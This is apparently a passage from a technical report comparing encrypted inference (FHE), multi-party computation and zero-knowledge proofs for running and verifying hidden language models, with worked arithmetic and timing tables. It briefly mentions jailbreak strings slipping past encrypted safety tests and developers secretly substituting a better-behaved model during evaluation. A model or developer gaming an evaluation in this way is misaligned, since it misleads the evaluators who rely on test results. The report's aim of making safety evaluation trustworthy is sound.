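Encrypting the weights too would hide them from the operator, but it would take much more computation, and the parties would have to share the decryption key. In the FELID fine-tuning experiments, multiplying by an encrypted matrix took 18.5 times as long as multiplying by a plaintext one. THEMIS, which runs Llama-3-8B, spends about 5.3 of its 11 seconds per layer multiplying by weights. If encrypting the weights slowed those multiplications by the same factor, a prompt that now takes six minutes would take nearly an hour.

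Memory would also be a problem. The weights of Llama-3-8B normally fill about 16 gigabytes. Cerium's layout repeats each weight many times to line it up with the encrypted numbers, which would take 112 terabytes. Cerium reduces this to 982 gigabytes by storing repeated values once, but encrypting the weights would destroy the patterns this method relies on.

### Where the time goes

A layer of Llama-3-8B has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block. In attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, turns the scores into proportions with softmax, and adds up the values, weighted by those proportions. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, using three large weight matrices and an activation function.

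Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe THEMIS in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. They time a middle layer on one H100, a data-centre GPU, with a 128-token prompt.

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 4.32 |
| Bootstrapping | 2.30 |
| Attention scores, softmax and weighted sums | 1.40 |
| Rearranging numbers between stages | 1.27 |
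| Computing queries, keys and values | 1.09 |
| Normalisation | 0.49 |
| Attention's output matrix | 0.24 |
| Other | 0.01 |
| Total | 11.12 |

Multiplying by the weights takes the most time, even though the weights are unencrypted. When Fan and colleagues adapted the packing method of THOR, an earlier system for the smaller model BERT, the same layer took much longer, at 60.87 seconds. Much of the difference came from encoding, which turns plaintext weights into polynomials that CKKS can use. In the first layer, arranging and encoding the weights took 30.3 seconds with the THOR method and 1.1 seconds with THEMIS, which reuses each encoded weight with several ciphertexts.

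Bootstrapping can take a larger share of the running time in other systems. Cerium needs 5,890 bootstrapping operations for one 128-token prompt. In a separate benchmark, one operation took 14.5 milliseconds on a B200, a newer GPU. At that speed, all 5,890 would take 85 seconds, about a third of Cerium's total running time on that GPU.

Normalisation scales each token's list to a standard size, which requires an inverse square root. THEMIS computes this with polynomials whose average degree is more than 200. They still run quickly, because each token needs only one inverse square root and a single ciphertext can hold many of them. But each evaluation uses about eight levels, which adds to the need for bootstrapping. The activation function's polynomials have an average degree of only 23, but the server has to apply them to 14,336 numbers per token.

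For softmax, Fan and colleagues use a method by Cho and colleagues that avoids computing exponentials over a wide range. It relies on this identity:

Softmax(2x)ᵢ = Softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ Softmax(x)ⱼ²

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0. The server halves the scores to 1 and 0, whose softmax is 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring these gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.881 and 0.119, the correct softmax of 2 and 0. Most layers need two such rounds, and the last needs five. The server has to square a value for every score, but the division needs only one number per row. The server can therefore gather those numbers into a few ciphertexts and do the deep part of the calculation, including the bootstrapping, only on them.

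### Unusually large numbers

Language models produce a few internal numbers that are much larger than the rest. These outliers widen the range that each polynomial must cover, so the polynomial needs a higher degree and every other number takes more computation to process.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces the outliers in two ways without retraining the model. The first is to put a few extra tokens before the prompt, which absorb some of the extreme values. The second is to rotate each token's list of numbers, treated as a vector, which spreads an outlier over many coordinates. For example, if one of 4,096 numbers is 64 and the rest are 0, a suitable rotation turns them into 4,096 numbers of size 1. Much of the rotation can be built into the weights beforehand, so that part adds nothing to the encrypted computation.

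The ranges still come from measurements on ordinary text. Fan and colleagues record the largest and smallest values they observe and widen the range by a factor of 1.2. This is a concern for safety testing because its prompts are often deliberately strange. A string of symbols designed to bypass a model's safeguards might push a hidden number outside its range, and the server would return nonsense without detecting the error. The institute might then record an attack as failed when it would have worked on the real model. Jayashankar and colleagues list robustness to adversarial and unfamiliar inputs as a problem for future work.

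### Packing and caching

A good packing method puts numbers where the next step needs them, which avoids rotations. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from FELID's) combines two layouts to do this.

Suppose two tokens have the lists (1, 2) and (3, 4). Column packing puts the first number of every token in one ciphertext, (1, 3), and the second in another, (2, 4). If a column of the weight matrix is (5, 6), the server multiplies the first ciphertext by 5 and the second by 6, then adds the results to get (17, 39). These are the correct outputs for the two tokens, and the server computes them without any rotation.

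Now suppose the tokens' queries are 1 and 3 and their keys are 2 and 4. The server multiplies (1, 3) by (2, 4) to get (2, 12), which holds each token's score with itself. It rotates the keys to (4, 2) and multiplies again to get (4, 6), which holds each token's score with the other. The first token's scores, 2 and 4, are now in the first slot of two different ciphertexts. Softmax adds up numbers derived from each token's scores, and the server can do that by adding ciphertexts, again without rotation.

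With BERT-base, a model of about 110 million weights, this removes 2,448 rotations from softmax and normalisation. The matrix multiplications need 9,648 rotations, less than half as many as in THOR. However, a 128-token prompt fills only 128 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots, so MOAI packs up to 256 prompts together and reports an average time of 2.36 minutes per prompt. If that average comes from a full batch, the batch takes about ten hours, and no answer arrives before the end. That is too slow for a person waiting for a reply, but it might be acceptable to an institute with hundreds of questions under one key.

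Generating text creates a different packing problem. After processing the prompt, a model produces one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Ordinary systems store these in a cache because recomputing them each time would repeat most of the work. Earlier encrypted systems used fixed-size layouts, so the server could not easily add another token.

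*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) arranges the encrypted cache so that it can grow. One token's 4,096 numbers take up only an eighth of a ciphertext, so Cachemir fills the ciphertext with eight interleaved copies and multiplies each by a different part of the weight matrix at the same time. It also chooses more carefully where to bootstrap, which nearly halves bootstrapping time. Yu and colleagues report that caching reduces running time by a factor of 11 to 133 compared with THOR, which has no cache.

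Park and colleagues reduce the work further by encrypting only the end of the prompt. In models like Llama, the computation for each token uses only that token and the ones before it, so the server can process the public beginning in plaintext and cache the result. They tested this on 4,096 tokens, with the last 128 encrypted. An institute could use this for a benchmark with long public instructions followed by a short secret question, but it wouldn't help with a long secret document.

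### Published timings

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that divides encrypted calculations among several GPUs. The table compares it with the other systems.

| System | Model and prompt | Hardware | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | 1 B200; 8 B200s | 241 s; 43 s | End-to-end, up to the first new token |
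| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens and 2 public | 1 H100; 8 H100s | 94.5 s; 25.3 s | Whole model, processing the prompt |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s | All 32 layers in sequence, without the client's work |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s, then 33 s per new token | One layer's time multiplied by 32 |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Under 100 s per new token | Generation only |
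| MOAI | BERT-base, 128 tokens | 1 H200 | 2.36 minutes | Average per prompt in a batch |

Without encryption, Jayashankar and colleagues' 128-token prompt takes 0.02 seconds on one B200, so encryption slows it by a factor of about 12,000. Because 0.02 is rounded, the true factor could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 16,000. Their H100 times, 370 seconds encrypted and 0.03 seconds unencrypted, give a similar factor. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, a survey of the field by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), also puts the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude.

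The slowdown from encryption is shrinking quickly. Park and colleagues report that the first version of Cerium, from 2025, took 134 seconds on eight B200 GPUs. The 2026 version takes 43 seconds, also on eight B200s. TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds on one H100, only about 3,000 times the unencrypted time that Jayashankar and colleagues measured.

That improvement comes mainly from a better arrangement of the calculation, not from the TurboFHE compiler. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's own method on one H100, both systems took about 10.6 seconds per layer, or around 340 seconds for the model. The 94.5-second result comes from a different method, which they rebuilt from a later version of Park and colleagues' work and which is more than three times faster on the same GPU. Better arrangements may bring further gains.

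The reliability of a total time also depends on how researchers calculate it. Multiplying one layer's time by 32 seems fairly safe. For THEMIS this would give 356 seconds, slightly below the measured 366 because a few layers need extra softmax rounds. Adding up separate benchmarks of individual operations is riskier. *MOAI* criticises an earlier system, NEXUS, for doing this, because NEXUS's operations used incompatible layouts and the total left out the time to convert between them. These conversions take 11% of a layer's time in THEMIS, even though Fan and colleagues designed it to avoid them.

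The accuracy results are encouraging but limited. With BERT-base, Cerium scored 69.3% on a test of whether one text implies another, the same as in plaintext. Jayashankar and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B only on multiple-choice questions, because 128 tokens is too short for the standard benchmarks. Fan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In plaintext, replacing the functions with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79, but their paper leaves the encrypted score blank. In a separate test, three encrypted runs all produced the expected next token.

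An evaluator should also check which model a system runs. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed both encrypt the whole prompt and run a standard model without retraining or replacing parts of it. A retrained model might refuse different requests from the original, so a safety test of one would be weak evidence of the other's safety.

### What a benchmark or a training run would cost

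These estimates are calculated from published figures, not measured. Suppose an institute has a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each 128 tokens long. At 241 seconds per question on one B200, Cerium would take 67 hours to produce the first token of every answer, which would be enough for a multiple-choice test. TurboFHE would take about 26 hours on one H100.

Written answers would take far longer. At Park and colleagues' 33 seconds per new token, a 200-token answer takes about 1.8 hours after the prompt has been processed, so 1,000 answers would take 76 days on eight GPUs. These figures don't include choosing each token. The server produces an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary, and the simplest approach is for the client to decrypt the scores, pick a token, encrypt it and send it back. The institute would then have to stay online for the whole test. Researchers have proposed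 ways to choose tokens under encryption, but they add more computation.

A determined, well-funded institute could finish a short benchmark in a day by running separate questions on separate machines. Training would take far more computation. Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B lists about 1.3 million GPU-hours of training on H100s. Multiplying this by 12,000 gives about 16 billion GPU-hours, which would occupy 1.8 million GPUs for a year. Even with TurboFHE's factor of about 3,000, training would occupy nearly half a million GPUs for a year.

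Training would probably cost more than this, for several reasons:

- The slowdown factor comes from a forward pass with plaintext weights, while training on secret data needs encrypted weights and more bootstrapping.
- Pretraining uses passages of thousands of tokens. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the length, so an encrypted passage 32 times as long has about 1,000 times as many.
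- A short prompt doesn't keep a GPU fully busy in plaintext, while a training run comes closer to doing so. The comparison therefore flatters encryption.

Cerium takes about 2.9 seconds per token on one H100, and Meta trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens. At that speed, one forward pass over those tokens would take 12 billion GPU-hours. The backward pass normally takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training would take about 36 billion GPU-hours, before counting the extra computation for encrypted weights.

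Larger training batches might allow better packing, which would reduce these figures somewhat, but the figures would have to fall by a factor of thousands before encrypted pretraining became affordable even for a model this small.

### Dedicated chips

Several groups have designed chips for the modular arithmetic of FHE. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium, running on eight B200s, with four of these designs on bootstrapping and smaller models. Cerium roughly matched one called CraterLake. The fastest design, a group of eight chips called Cinnamon-8, was 4.4 times faster than Cerium.

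However, the chips' times were simulated, not measured on working hardware. The designs also follow a schedule fixed in advance and cannot fetch data from a host computer's memory on demand. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, this means they can't run a model like Llama-3-8B, whose data doesn't fit in the chips' own memory.

If a future chip solved that problem and kept the 4.4-fold advantage, a 128-token prompt would take about 10 seconds instead of 43. That is still around 500 times as long as one ordinary GPU takes without encryption. Dedicated chips could make encrypted inference much more useful, but this comparison gives no reason to expect that they alone would make it as fast as unencrypted inference.

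### Claims of near-plaintext speed

Some companies advertise encrypted inference at almost the speed of ordinary inference. Published measurements make this implausible for CKKS with a model of this size. The fastest bootstrapping operation that Jayashankar and colleagues report takes 7.5 milliseconds on eight B200s. Processing the whole prompt unencrypted takes about 20 milliseconds on one B200. Three bootstrapping operations would take longer than that, and Cerium needs thousands.

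A company could reach near-plaintext speed by protecting less, either by encrypting only a small part of the prompt or by replacing encryption with a lighter disguise. Equivariant Encryption takes the second approach, transforming the data so that a network's ordinary operations still work on it. Its promoters claim almost no overhead.

A simple scheme that reorders the numbers shows both the appeal and the danger of this approach. In the earlier one-layer example, the inputs were (0.1, 0.2), the weight matrix had rows (1, 2) and (−3, −1), and the results were 0.5 and −0.5. Now the client secretly swaps the inputs to (0.2, 0.1). The operator receives the matrix with its rows and columns swapped to match, giving rows (−1, −3) and (2, 1). With the usual amount of work, it calculates −0.5 and 0.5, the right results in the wrong order. An activation function still works because it treats each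 number separately, and the client then swaps the results back.

But the operator has also seen the numbers 0.1 and 0.2. If the model is public, the operator can compare the two matrices, notice that (2, 1) is (1, 2) with its columns swapped, and undo the swap. The weights in a real model vary so much that the operator can match up the rows by their contents. This works even for a list of 4,096 numbers, which has far too many possible orders to try one by one.

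Mixing the numbers together instead of just reordering them makes most activation functions give the wrong answer, because applying ReLU to a sum is not the same as adding up the ReLUs. Few transformations therefore give exact results at full speed. A fixed transformation also lacks the fresh randomness of CKKS, so an operator that can apply it to its own inputs can test guesses about the client's.

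A commercial scheme may be more elaborate than this, and these attacks would not necessarily break it. But calling it "encryption" doesn't make it as secure as CKKS. To show that it is secure, the company would have to state exactly what an operator can see, then offer a proof or a long record of failed attacks by outsiders. Without either, an institute with dangerous test questions should assume that the operator can read them.

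## Computation split among several parties

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides data without the heavy arithmetic of FHE. It splits every secret number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives them to different parties. A party learns nothing from its own shares, but parties that pool enough of them can reconstruct all the secret data. The parties must exchange messages throughout the calculation, and this often takes more time than the arithmetic.

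### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

Suppose an institute's input is 7, a developer's weight is 5, and all arithmetic wraps round at 101. The institute picks 60 at random and gives it to party A. It gives 48 to party B, because 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps round to 7. The developer splits its 5 into 90 and 16 in the same way.

The parties can add without exchanging messages. Party A adds its shares to get 150, which wraps to 49, and party B adds its shares to get 64. Together these make 113, which wraps to 12, the correct sum. Multiplying by a public number also takes no messages, since each party multiplies its own share by that number.

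Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the product includes terms that multiply one of A's shares by one of B's. The usual solution, which Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance. Here a dealer has chosen 3, 4 and 12 and split each number between the parties.

| Number | Party A's share | Party B's share | Total modulo 101 |
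|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Weight y | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| Random a | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| Random b | 30 | 75 | 4 |
| Product c = ab | 99 | 14 | 12 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. A gets 10 and 60, and B gets 95 and 42.
2. They exchange these results and add them up. Both now know that x − a = 4 and y − b = 1. This reveals nothing about x or y, because neither party knows a or b.
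3. Since x = a + 4 and y = b + 1, the product xy equals c + 4b + a + 4. Party A computes 99 + 4 × 30 + 50 + 4 = 273, which wraps to 71. Party B leaves out the final 4, so that only one party adds it, and gets 14 + 4 × 75 + 54 = 368, or 65.

The new shares add up to 136, which wraps to 35. Neither party has seen the 7, the 5 or the 35. The parties must then discard the triple, because reusing a mask would reveal the difference between two secrets.

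The parties can send the values for many independent multiplications in one message, so a whole matrix multiplication takes one exchange, or round, but a multiplication that uses the result of an earlier one needs another round. If a message and its reply take 70 milliseconds, as they might between continents, 1,000 successive rounds take at least 70 seconds, however fast the computers are.

### Comparisons and activation functions

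To compute an activation function such as ReLU, the parties must determine whether a hidden number is negative. In the example, −7 is stored as 94, and its shares look as random as those of 7. The parties can convert their shares into shares of individual bits, then add the two original shares bit by bit to find the sign. Each AND in that addition is a multiplication modulo 2 and needs its own triple. With 64-bit numbers, a well-arranged addition takes about six rounds.

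The result is a hidden bit, which the parties can multiply by other hidden numbers to choose between formulas. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) computes the activation function GELU this way. It compares the input with −4, −1.95 and 3, and uses zero below −4, a different polynomial in each of the two middle ranges, and the input itself above 3. The parties evaluate every piece, and multiplying by the hidden bits sets all but one to zero. The largest error is about 0.014.

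Garbled circuits, which Yao devised in the 1980s, need only a few rounds of communication, no matter how deep the calculation is. Party A writes the calculation as a network of logic gates and picks two random labels for each wire, one meaning 0 and the other 1. For each AND gate, Party A encrypts the correct output label under each of the four pairs of input labels and shuffles the results. Party B holds one label per input wire, so it can decrypt only one of the four results. It uses the label it recovers at the next gate without knowing whether that label means 0 or 1.

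Party B gets the labels for its own inputs through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver takes one of several messages without the sender learning which one. *SecureRouter* (2026) also uses oblivious transfer to fetch the weights of the model a hidden router has chosen.

Garbled circuits require a lot of communication. A standard modern version sends 32 bytes per AND gate, and multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes about 4,000 AND gates. Multiplying a 128-token input by one 768-by-768 weight matrix would therefore require sending about 10 terabytes. Designers who use garbled circuits usually use them only for comparisons and multiply matrices by other methods.

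Function secret sharing moves most of the work to a preparation stage. To let two parties test whether a hidden number is negative, a dealer could pick a random mask, say 20, and write a table of answers shifted by 20 places, so that entry 27 holds the answer for 7. The dealer splits every entry into two random-looking shares and gives each party a table containing one share of each entry. Later, the parties reveal the masked input, 27, and each looks up entry 27 in its own table to get its share of the answer.

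A full table for a 64-bit number would have 2⁶⁴ entries, so function secret sharing compresses it into a short key from which a party can compute any entry. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses such keys to make comparisons and to look up shares of the right polynomial's coefficients. Each key works only once, and a language model needs millions of them.

### Who must not collude

In a two-party protocol, the data stays secret even if one party tries to infer it from what it sees, provided the other doesn't help. Some protocols for many parties stay secure even if all but one collude, a setting called a dishonest majority. These protocols generally need triples or similar material, which the parties can generate themselves with slower cryptography or get from a dealer.

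Using a dealer is faster but adds another way to cheat. In the example, the dealer knows that a is 3. If party A tells it that x − a is 4, the dealer can work out that x is 7. By sharing such values with the dealer, one dishonest party can expose everything the dealer's masks protect.

Three-party protocols often assume an honest majority, meaning that at most one party is dishonest. PUMA splits each number into three pieces and gives each party two of them. For example, 7 could become 20, 30 and 58, with A holding 20 and 30, B holding 30 and 58, and C holding 58 and 20. For every product of two pieces, some party already holds both, so the parties need no triples and each sends only one number per multiplication. But any two parties together hold all three pieces, so they can read the weights, the questions and the answers.

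These guarantees cover secrecy, not the correctness of the result. In an honest-but-curious protocol, if party B adds 1 to its final share in the worked example, the result becomes 36 and nobody notices. Protocols that resist malicious parties attach a tag to each shared number, calculated with a key that no single party knows. A party that changes the number then has to guess the matching change to the tag. The tags add computation and messages. PUMA and FuseFSS don't protect against malicious parties, though Ma and colleagues cite SHARK, a 2025 system that does so with function secret sharing. Even such a protocol wouldn't stop a developer from secret-sharing the weights of a better-behaved model at the start.

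MPC gives good control over who reads the result, as long as the parties don't collude. The answers can stay split while the parties calculate a score, and only the institute needs to receive the shares of that score. As with threshold decryption, either party in a two-party protocol can block the result by withholding its share.

### Language models under MPC

In 2023, Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on three servers. With an eight-token prompt, the first new token took 200 seconds, less than the "five minutes" in the paper's title, and the second took another 164. The system hid both the prompt and the weights from the servers. It also hid the initial look-up of each token's embedding by comparing the hidden token with every entry in the vocabulary. FHE systems usually leave this look-up to the client.

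Ma and colleagues ran the same model in 5.6 seconds for 16 tokens and 8.9 seconds for 64. Much of the difference from Dong and colleagues' result comes from easier conditions. Ma and colleagues used GPUs instead of ordinary processors, treated the weights as public by default, and excluded key generation from their timings, which took another four to five seconds.

| System and task | Parties | Who can read the weights | Round trip | Time | Data |
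|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | Three | None of the three | 0.1 ms | 200 s | 1.8 GB |
| PUMA, BERT-base, 128 tokens | Three | None of the three | 1 ms | 34 s | 10.8 GB |
| FuseFSS, LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | Two and a dealer | Everyone | Local GPUs | 8.9 s | 134 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS, BERT-base, 128 tokens | Two and a dealer | Everyone | Local GPUs | 1.1 s | 0.9 GB, plus 13.7 GB of keys |

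The keys are a serious practical problem. At one gigabyte per second, sending 134 gigabytes takes more than two minutes, about 15 times as long as the calculation. An institute with 1,000 questions of 64 tokens each could process them in two and a half hours, but only after someone had generated and delivered 134 terabytes of keys.

### Combining MPC with FHE

Large matrix multiplications with secret weights require the parties to exchange a lot of data under MPC, while functions such as softmax use up many levels under FHE. Hybrid systems therefore multiply matrices under FHE and compute the other functions with MPC. In *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the client holds the decryption key and the server holds the weights in plaintext.

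To switch from FHE to MPC, the server adds a random mask to the ciphertext and sends the masked ciphertext to the client. For example, with a hidden number of 5, a mask of 8 and arithmetic modulo 10, the client decrypts 3 and the server keeps 2, which is −8 modulo 10. The 3 and the 2 are shares of 5. After the MPC step, the client encrypts its share of the result and the server adds its own share to that ciphertext. The new ciphertext has fresh levels, so the system never needs bootstrapping.

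EncFormer takes 2.1 minutes to run BERT-base on 128 tokens over a local network, and 8.9 minutes over a slow connection with 80-millisecond round trips. The same task takes 4.5 milliseconds without encryption, so EncFormer is about 28,000 to 119,000 times slower. Progress has still been fast, as BOLT, a hybrid system from 2024, reported 15.5 minutes on a local network.

Zhu and colleagues also compared EncFormer with two FHE-only systems, using the same FHE library for all three. On a local network, one layer took 180 seconds with EncFormer, compared with 344 for Powerformer and 623 for THOR. EncFormer took 218 seconds over the slower wide-area network. But this library is roughly ten times slower than the one they used for their main results. If all the FHE work ran ten times faster, Powerformer would take about 34 seconds per layer, while EncFormer would take about 63 over the wide-area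 network because its MPC part wouldn't speed up. EncFormer's advantage over that network may disappear as FHE software improves.

An institute could use this arrangement to test a model on the developer's computers without trusting a third party. However, EncFormer needs a version of the model retrained with simpler functions. On a test of whether one text implies another, this version scored 70.0%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary model. A safety evaluator would have to show that retraining had not changed the behaviour being tested.

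Long inputs are difficult because attention compares every pair of tokens. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running Mamba-2, which reads tokens in sequence and updates a running summary. A 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one GPU, or 36 minutes on four. This approach helps only if the model being tested uses the Mamba-2 design.

### One task, three methods

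*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares FHE with two kinds of MPC on the same hardware. The paper's version of BERT-base processed one 128-token input at a time. The table gives the time in seconds after preparation, and then the total including preparation.

| Network | MPC with shared bits | MPC with function secret sharing | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s, 0.02 ms round trip | 8.2; 9.1 | 2.3; 24 | 149 |
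| 1 GB/s, 70 ms round trip | 186; 187 | 34; 55 | 149 |
| 70 MB/s, 70 ms round trip | 232; 243 | 47; 301 | 149 |

MPC is much faster than FHE on a local network. On the slowest network, FHE is faster than both kinds of MPC when preparation time is included, and function secret sharing goes from fastest to slowest. The FHE time is partly an estimate because some layers didn't fit in the GPU's memory. It also comes from NEXUS, which *MOAI* criticised for leaving out conversions between layouts, so the real time could be longer.

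Processing inputs in batches changes the ranking again. With 128 inputs at once on the slowest network, MPC with shared bits takes about 59 seconds per input, including preparation, because each round of communication serves the whole batch. FHE still takes 149 seconds per input. An institute can run a benchmark's questions as a batch, so the batched time is more relevant to it than the time for a single question.

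Huang and colleagues ran both parties on one machine and calculated the wide-area network time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages. Ma and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues calculated their wide-area times in much the same way, but the round counts don't always agree. Huang and colleagues' times for Sigma, the function-secret-sharing system in their test, imply about 450 round trips per input. Ma and colleagues' projections for Sigma on a similar task imply about 1,100, which would take 77 seconds at 70 milliseconds each.

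### Training

MPC avoids several problems that make encrypted training difficult. It does not need bootstrapping or polynomials that fail outside a fixed range, and the parties can agree to reveal only the loss after each step.

In 2017, Mohassel and Zhang's SecureML trained regression models and small neural networks on data split between two servers. SecureNN extended training to three parties in 2019, and Orca applied function secret sharing and GPUs to training in 2024. For large language models, SecP-Tuning (2025) uses prompt tuning, a lighter method that trains some extra inputs without changing the model's weights.

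Ma and colleagues' inference figures give a rough idea of what pretraining would take. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, each additional token takes about 0.09 seconds on a pair of GPUs and needs 1.6 gigabytes of keys. At that rate, one forward pass over 15 trillion tokens would take about 770 million GPU-hours and 24 billion terabytes of keys. The backward pass would bring the total to around 2.3 billion GPU-hours, compared with the 1.3 million that Meta used and the 36 billion estimated for FHE. The real figures would be higher, because weights trained on secret data must also be secret.

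### Parties for a safety evaluation

The developer and the institute could themselves be the two parties. Collusion would then hardly matter, because each could only give away its own secret. The institute would hold a share of the weights, which is useless to a thief without the developer's share. The institute would need enough hardware to do half the computation and protection against a malicious developer.

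The developer and the government institute would still have to agree on a dealer or do without one. Dong and colleagues note that their three roles can go to the model owner, the client and an outside dealer. If a regulator were the dealer, the developer could reasonably treat it and the institute as one party. The institute would have the same worry about a cloud company that hosts the developer or has invested in it.

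Two rival cloud companies could instead run the calculation for both sides. Each would risk its reputation by colluding, and neither would gain much from the test's result. But collusion leaves no trace in the protocol, and it can happen years later if both companies keep their shares. A single government might also be able to order both companies to hand over their shares, and an intruder could use the same software flaw to break into both.

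The parties' independence also affects speed. Huang and colleagues treat wide-area networks as the realistic case because parties in one building under one provider's control are hard to accept as independent. Using separate companies with data centres in the same city would be a reasonable compromise. With a round trip of one millisecond, even the roughly 2,500 rounds per batch that Huang and colleagues' figures imply for MPC with shared bits would add only 2.5 seconds.

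## Proofs that a hidden model was run or trained as claimed

An evaluator that never sees a model's weights needs another way to know that the promised model produced the scores. Encrypting or splitting the data doesn't provide one, because a developer can substitute a better-behaved model in either kind of protocol. A customer that pays a cloud company to train a model has a similar problem, since the company can save money by stopping the training early.

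Zero-knowledge proofs address both problems. The party that does the computation (the prover) sends a proof for another party (the verifier) to check. But the prover still sees everything that goes into the computation, so these proofs hide the weights from the evaluator but not from the operator.

### Committing to the weights

Before the test, the developer has to fix which weights it will use. It could do this by adding a long random number to the weights file, running the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishing the fingerprint. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It is binding because nobody knows how to find a different file with the same fingerprint, and hiding because the random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights.

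A verifier would need the whole file to check a plain hash. Proof systems for neural networks instead use polynomial commitments, which treat the weights as values of a polynomial. The developer can later disclose the polynomial's value at one point and prove that it matches the commitment, without revealing the rest. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports an 11-megabyte commitment to a model with 13 billion weights, which took 986 seconds to produce. A developer has to commit to each model only once.

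These commitments rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. A developer with such a machine could pass off different weights as the committed ones, though the machine wouldn't help an outsider read the committed weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses its questions, so the developer cannot tune the weights to those questions.

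### Freivalds's test

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications, but a test that Freivalds devised in the 1970s checks the answer with about 3n².

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product, C, has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random list r = (1, 2) and does two short calculations:

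- It multiplies B by r to get (17, 23), then multiplies A by that to get (63, 143).
- It multiplies C by r, which also gives (63, 143).

If the prover had changed the last entry of C from 50 to 51, the second calculation would have given (63, 145), and the verifier would have rejected C.

If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and the verifier picks each entry of r at random from all p values, a wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/p. This is because, for any wrong entry of C, only one value of the entry of r that multiplies it lets that row pass once the other entries of r are fixed. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

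The verifier has to keep r secret until the prover has committed to C. A prover that knew r was (1, 2) could change the second row of C to (45, 49), which is wrong but still gives 143.

### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds's test requires the verifier to have both matrices, and here one of them may contain secret weights. The sum-check protocol reduces the claim about the whole product to a claim about one value of each hidden matrix. It begins by numbering the rows and columns 0 and 1 and turning each matrix into a polynomial:

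A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z

C(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz

For example, A(1, 0) is 3, the first entry in the second row. The rule for multiplying matrices becomes C(x, z) = A(x, 0)B(0, z) + A(x, 1)B(1, z). If this equation holds for every row and column, it also holds when x and z are numbers other than 0 and 1, which lets the verifier test the whole matrix at once.

1. The verifier picks x = 2 and z = 3 at random. The prover's matrix gives C(2, 3) = 100, so the prover must show that the two products on the right add up to 100.
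2. The prover sends the polynomial g(y) = A(2, y)B(y, 3), which is 40 + 18y + 2y². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks y = 4 at random and calculates g(4) = 144. The prover discloses that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, and proves that both values match its commitments. Since 9 × 16 = 144, the verifier accepts.

With 51 in place of 50, C(2, 3) would be 106. The prover would need a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 40 + 24y + 2y². At y = 4 this gives 168, which doesn't match 9 × 16 = 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points, and real systems choose y from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

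A matrix with 4,096 columns needs 12 such rounds, because 4,096 is 2¹² and each round handles one binary digit of the column number. The verifier's work therefore grows very slowly with the size of the matrix.

### Proving a whole network

Liang and colleagues' protocol works backward from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about the layer's weights and another about its input, which is the previous layer's output. The final claim is about the questions, which the auditor knows, so the auditor can check that claim directly.

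Activation functions need a different method, because they are not sums and products. The prover instead shows that every pair of input and output appears in a public table. Sun and colleagues do this with fractions. Suppose the hidden values are 2, 2 and 5, and the table contains 1, 2 and 5. The prover counts how often it used each table entry, which gives 0, 2 and 1, and proves that:

1/(X+2) + 1/(X+2) + 1/(X+5) = 0/(X+1) + 2/(X+2) + 1/(X+5)

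The verifier tests this equation at one random X. If a hidden value were 7, the left side would contain 1/(X+7), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal.

A table covering every possible input to softmax would be far too large, so Sun and colleagues split each input into digits. For example, e⁻³⁷ is e⁻³⁰ × e⁻⁷, so two tables of ten entries can replace one with a hundred. Their system uses five tables of 65,536 entries each. It avoids proving the division in softmax by checking that each row of proportions adds up to 1.

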